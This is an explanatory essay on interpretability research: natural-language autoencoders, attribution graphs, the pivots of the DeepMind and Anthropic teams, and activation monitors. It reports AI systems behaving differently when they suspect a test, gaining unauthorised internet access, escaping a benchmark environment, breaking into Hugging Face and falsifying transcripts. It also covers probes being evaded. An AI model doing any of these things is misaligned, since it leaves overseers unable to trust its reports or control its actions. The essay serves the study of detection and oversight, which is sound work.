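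An oracle can learn only from questions with known answers, but people mostly want to use it on questions nobody can answer. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this limit. Their method uses two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from that text alone. If it succeeds, the text must contain much of the information in the activation.

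At first the copies produce nonsense, since they have never received an activation from the middle of a model as input. The researchers therefore start by training them on summaries of the preceding text, written by another model. In the main stage, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and training reinforces those from which the reconstructor gets closest to the original. They report the result as

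$$1-\frac{\text{mean squared error of the reconstruction}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

This score is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation and 1 for a perfect one. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This procedure doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two models could have ended up using a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

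They also checked whether the descriptions mention things that the activations should contain, and on average the results improved with training. Some gains were small, such as a rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test with Claude Opus 4.6.

Editing the description allows a causal test. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line of the rhyme with "rabbit". The description of its activations at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse (and "habit" to "house", and carrots to cheese), converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at that point. The model then changed its rhyme about half the time, mostly to "mouse" or "house".

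That experiment might only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes a model write "mouse", but a second one is harder to explain that way. The user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one. The researchers then edited the description so that even numbers brought a penalty. The model gave odd numbers more often, and changing the activations randomly had less effect. The edit didn't specify which number to write, so the description must have captured something that the choice depended on.

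Attribution graphs can serve as an independent check on the descriptions. In one test, the model had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator and then returned to that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Features for "ends in 91" were active while the model processed the problem, and the model later attended to them more strongly than to the calculator's answer.

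### Descriptions of things that are not there

The descriptions often contain plainly false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle that the text never names. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

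This might happen because a text can work if it leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation, and naming the wrong book from the right dynasty may work almost as well as naming the right one. Deleting a single true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a single false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims.

Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check them by other means.

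These rules come from claims about the input, which anyone can check against the text. The interesting claims are about what the model represents but doesn't write, such as a suspicion that the user is testing it, and these can't be checked that way. Recurring themes are probably more reliable for these claims too, but nobody has been able to measure this directly.

Activation oracles have the same weakness, and the question they are asked can make it worse. Simple changes of wording shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percent in either direction. When researchers asked one oracle why a model had given a particular answer to a query about bypassing electronic locks, it produced an irrelevant story about memorable brand names. Asking an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker also suggests an answer. A verbalizer gets no such hint, so if it mentions Russian, that is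 better evidence that the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

Even a correct description covers less than a graph does, because it includes only what information is present at one token in one layer, not where that information came from or whether the model used it.

### Why the next prompt needs a new explanation

In the diabetes model, a short sum over measured inputs completely explained one patient's log-odds, and the same weights applied to every other patient. An attribution graph for a language model has a similar form, since the input to each feature is a sum of contributions. But the graph contains many such sums, one feeding into the next, with a threshold after each. People or models name the features based on examples, and some of the contributions are error terms with no name. The weights also include the model's attention on this particular prompt, so changing one word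 may change them.

The explanation for one input sometimes carries over to another. The graph for Oakland looked like the one for Dallas, with California in place of Texas, but the researchers learned this by building the second graph.

Kamath and colleagues got a different result when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers questions about the colour of a banana. The model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Some attention heads respond when the colour fits the fruit, and different heads respond when it doesn't. The researchers found no clear sign of the expected method, which is to recall the colour of bananas and compare it with the colour in the question. Tracing only the question about yellow would have missed the heads that produce the answer for red, much as the formula for one side of the thermometer network omits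 the neuron that determines the output on the other side.

The features may also change from prompt to prompt. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts, and in larger transcoders the features were narrower still. A feature that does reappear can matter for a different reason. For example, one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to law and government in Texas. Its connection to law is irrelevant to the capital but could be what matters most in a question about a court.

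It would be better to have weights between features that hold for every prompt, as in logistic regression. The transcoder supplies such weights for direct connections, which don't pass through attention. But millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, even if the two are never active together. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature that makes the model name a game, many of the connected features had no clear link to games. The list became much more sensible once they accounted for how often two features are active together. However, the result then depends on the texts used for counting, and it misses features that suppress another feature, because the two are seldom active together.

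They had more success with addition. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of the 10,000 sums. Most connections in the resulting network made sense, and it extended the explanation of 36 + 59 to other sums. For example, features for "6 + 9" and for "7 + 8" both feed into features for numbers that end in 5.

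## What AI laboratories have been able to use

An attribution graph takes hours to analyse and explains how a model produced a single token, while an AI company has to decide whether to release a model that will answer many millions of questions. Two of the best-known teams that set out to reverse-engineer large models have moved most of their effort to research that has more immediate uses.

### Why two teams changed their aims

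Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its change of approach in December 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach, and that the useful results so far came from very incomplete understanding. They accept that more time and investment might change this, and they don't ask others to stop. Neel Nanda has firsthand experience of the ambitious approach, as first author of the paper on its most successful case, which worked out the network for addition modulo 113.

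The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. At first, it measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder rebuilt a model's activations with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but it was unclear how much a smaller error mattered when a perfect reconstruction was unrealistic. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda recalls learning little from the first half of that year and more once the team tried the autoencoders on specific tasks. The autoencoders were good at suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. When the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change, simple methods such as linear probes did better, as in the test with harmful prompts.

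The team therefore now ties its projects to proxy tasks, which are tests that researchers can run today and that stand in for something they can't test yet. If the long-term aim is to stop future models from noticing that they are being tested, the proxy task could be to stop a current model from noticing. A proxy task is good only if success would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. Researchers may still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would confirm what they have found.

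Nanda also thinks the field has concentrated too much on the hope of reverse-engineering a model completely and so being certain that it contains no deception. He would rather explain particular actions. If a model puts a security hole into important monitoring code, for example, it may have done so on purpose or because it was confused, and the company needs a rigorous case for one or the other before anyone will respond properly. That case only has to explain one episode, rather than cover every possible input, but even this can be difficult. The DeepMind team admits, in a passage quoted in Henry's *Unread, Not Unreadable* (2026), that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of written reasoning.

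Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Its long-term programme, which produced the transcoders and attribution graphs, had been to break models into understandable components and describe how these work together. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that the team now concentrates on research that is likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also studies how models behave at less detailed levels of description. Lindsey reported that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, while translating activations into text is going well.

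Most of Lindsey's reasons concern what newer models do. Companies monitor their models largely by reading what they write, including their reasoning, and will learn less from this if models do more of the work without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps. OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so the company needs to find out why and explain it to the public. Lindsey also wants to anticipate how training will affect later models.

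Both teams give reasons such as slow progress or more urgent work for dropping the goal of full understanding, so neither announcement is evidence that the goal is impossible.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

Nanda's favourite example of useful interpretability comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company put it in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, and it misbehaved in none of them. But according to Henry, who summarises Anthropic's report on the model, in over 80 percent of the scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. If a model behaves well when it suspects a test, that is weak evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't.

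The researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that might represent the suspicion. To get one of the simplest, they took the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted those for "The following is a real scenario". Whatever the two sentences have in common cancels out, so the difference $v$ should mostly reflect the contrast between fictional and real. While the model worked on the scenarios, the researchers then moved its activations $h$ away from this direction:

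$$h' = h-\alpha v$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The model now mentioned tests less often. With some directions it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9 percent of cases, although in most settings the rate stayed between 0 and 5 percent.

Changing a model's activations can also disrupt it in ways unrelated to the intended concept. To check for this, the researchers repeated the experiment with random directions, which neither reduced the talk of tests nor brought back the misbehaviour. This is a good control, of the kind the dead salmon study recommends.

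This experiment used only a little understanding, all of it at the level of parts. The researchers found a direction, labeled it and showed what happens when they subtract it. They did not have to know which neurons compute the suspicion or how it affects the model's choices. The procedure resembles lowering one input of a logistic regression, except that they first had to guess which direction corresponds to the input. Nanda calls the method "incredibly stupid" and says that years of ambitious reverse-engineering contributed nothing to it. That seems a little unfair, because subtracting one activation from another makes sense only if models represent concepts as directions, and researchers had studied that idea long before anyone used it this way.

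Researchers at DeepMind and Anthropic interpret the result differently. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team writes that Sonnet 4.5 deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass the test, and gives a misbehaviour rate of roughly 8 percent. Anthropic's researchers, in Henry's account, think that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles. They also note that the worst result with steering was no worse than the previous model's rate of about 11 percent. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because on either one the misbehaviour should return once the model no longer suspects a test. The 8 percent figure is near the top of the range that Anthropic measured, so it is better to treat it as a worst case than as the model's true rate.

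### Why Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian

Partway through its training, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with their verbalizer, which describes activations in text. They examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model wrote in it. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from slight, misleading cues that the user's first language was not English.

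In the Russian conversation, the descriptions referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". That word alone therefore doesn't explain the answer. The researchers searched the training data and found faulty examples in which the prompt was in English but the answer was still in the original language. To do well on such examples, a model has to guess from the English prompt which other language to answer in.

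Here the researchers worked at the single-input level, one conversation at a time. Their explanation is more convincing than most because anyone with access to the data can confirm that the faulty examples exist. The verbalizer's descriptions only had to supply the idea, so nobody has to trust them. An engineer might also have found the examples by searching the data for prompts and answers in different languages, so the method may mainly have saved time. Proving that the faulty examples were the whole cause would require training the model again without them.

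The team also used the descriptions to look for cases where Opus 4.6 suspected a test but did not write this down. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so the researchers could only check that their measure behaved sensibly, which it did. The descriptions mentioned tests more often when the model was in a test than when it was talking to ordinary users, and less often after the researchers had rewritten a test to be more realistic. These results are a good reason to trust the measure for comparing large sets of conversations, but a weaker reason to trust any single description, because descriptions often contain false details.

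A third check used a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, so the root cause was known, and AI agents had to find it. Agents with a verbalizer did better than agents with other tools. They could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem, which an outside auditor would often be unable to see.

### Investigating the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error in another organisation's test environment had let the models reach the internet. A few days later, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. In all of these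 tests, the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These terms describe behaviour, not the mechanisms behind it, and Anthropic had already reported both faults in earlier models. When it published this diagnosis in August, the company was still analysing the incidents in depth and planning an independent review with METR, which evaluates AI models. Its *Alignment* page lists a later assessment of the incidents and an October report on other unintended actions by Claude.

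Lindsey writes that the interpretability team has put a lot of work into these investigations because they often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or on which circumstances influenced it. These are also single-input questions, but the output is a long series of actions instead of one token. The answers are harder to check than in the Russian case unless the investigators find something as concrete as a faulty training example. They can rerun the model with one circumstance changed, as with the vodka and the champagne, but a small early change may lead to a completely different series of actions.

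In another incident that summer, the investigators had no internal evidence. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Staff from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. The agents had looked into ways of falsifying these transcripts. METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better ones. According to Henry, the reports by METR and OpenAI don't mention activations or interpretability. METR could not run the main model again, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

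Henry concludes that companies should read activations, since an agent can't edit those the way it can edit a transcript. But OpenAI's account suggests a simpler remedy. The company says its existing system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, had it been running.

### Monitors that read activations

Some monitors check a model's activations while it works and raise an alarm when they find certain patterns. The simplest is a linear probe, a logistic regression that companies can use to monitor a deep network. Logistic regression is the most readable kind of model, and a probe's sum is as easy to calculate as the one in the diabetes model. But the probe is not very readable, because its inputs are thousands of activations without names.

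Lindsey reports that tools for translating activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use. They are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Henry, who builds probes, adds that his can detect whether a concept is present but not what the model intends. For example, a probe for fraud might respond the same way to a model planning a fraud and to a model helping an accountant uncover one. A probe may also stop working when the type of text changes. In 2021, researchers found a neuron in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to stand for one simple concept, but the pattern did not hold on a different dataset.

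A model can also change so that the probe no longer detects what it should. Henry cites experiments by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero. The result suggests that a company should be careful about training a model against its own monitor. It doesn't show that a model in ordinary use could evade a probe by itself, because the experimenters needed access to the probe or control over the model's training.

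A monitor that misses many problems can still be useful. Nanda, as Henry quotes him, regards interpretability as one layer of defence among several, which adds value as long as its mistakes differ from those of the other layers. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning misses 10 percent of problems and an activation monitor misses 50 percent. If their mistakes are independent, only 5 percent of problems get past both. If the activation monitor misses everything the first monitor misses, it adds nothing. To judge a new monitor, a company therefore needs to know which problems it catches as well as how many.

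### Whether partial understanding is enough

Nanda doubts that the field can achieve more. After interviewing him for a podcast, Wiblin reported that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead" and that Nanda sees no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI models are thinking.

Critics of this approach fear that researchers will pursue useful results instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that methods that have to compete with simpler ones on practical tasks survive because they perform better, not because they explain anything. Its example is the verbalizer, which may fabricate its descriptions and can't show which part of an activation led to them. One commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have achieved less if they had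 considered only plans that could work within ten years. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements.

The published cases give some support to both sides. Researchers traced the language switching to faulty data without having or needing an account of the model's mechanisms. But nobody can say why Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it suspected a test, and a fuller account of how the model makes such choices might explain this.

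Researchers at Goodfire still want a fuller account. Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run many experiments on a network's own neurons and connections, instead of training a second network to approximate the first. He had long been pessimistic, but he now calls his improved InceptionV1 the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands. He has much less evidence for the largest language models. Henry points out that Cammarata describes his one graph from a model with over a trillion parameters as "a hand-picked slice" and has not begun full audits at that scale.

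*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that some researchers were enthusiastic about the essay, but that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's estimate that 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, because Cammarata is counting neurons with a recognisable role, while Hilton is referring to the workings of the whole model, which nobody has an agreed way to measure. Business interest in the idea is nevertheless strong. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire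 or partnering with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

The two sides overlap. Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai co-wrote the 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues on the unsolved problems of reverse-engineering networks, and all three later signed the DeepMind team's post. Lindsey also co-wrote the paper. They presumably still think those problems are worth solving, but have become less willing to wait for the solutions.

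Nearly all the evidence that partial understanding is useful comes from laboratories reporting on their own models. They choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments because they have no access to the activations. The DeepMind team did publish its disappointing results with autoencoders, but a company has little reason to write up an audit in which the tools found nothing. The published cases therefore show that these methods have sometimes helped, but not how often.

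### Amodei's forecasts

In April 2025, before either team announced its change, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which he called an "MRI for AI". Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

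At the time, Amodei expected progress to come from finding more learned features and tracing the circuits that connect them. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case researchers had found at most 3 percent. Since then, the work on neurons has raised doubts about whether autoencoder features are the right things to count.

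His essay combines the goal of fully revealing how a model works with the goal of finding most of what is wrong with it. The second goal doesn't require a full explanation, just as a doctor can find a tumour without knowing what every cell is doing. Anthropic's team has since moved away from the first goal, but its work on monitors and investigations still serves the second.

It is too soon to judge the longer forecast, which runs until at least 2030. The goal for 2027 looks doubtful because Anthropic's team does not yet trust its monitors as a primary defence, and the company has at most about a year left, depending on whether "by 2027" includes that year. Amodei worried that AI would advance faster than interpretability, and Lindsey's concern about written reasoning is a specific example. If models write down less of their reasoning, the monitors have to catch more problems without help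 from the text.
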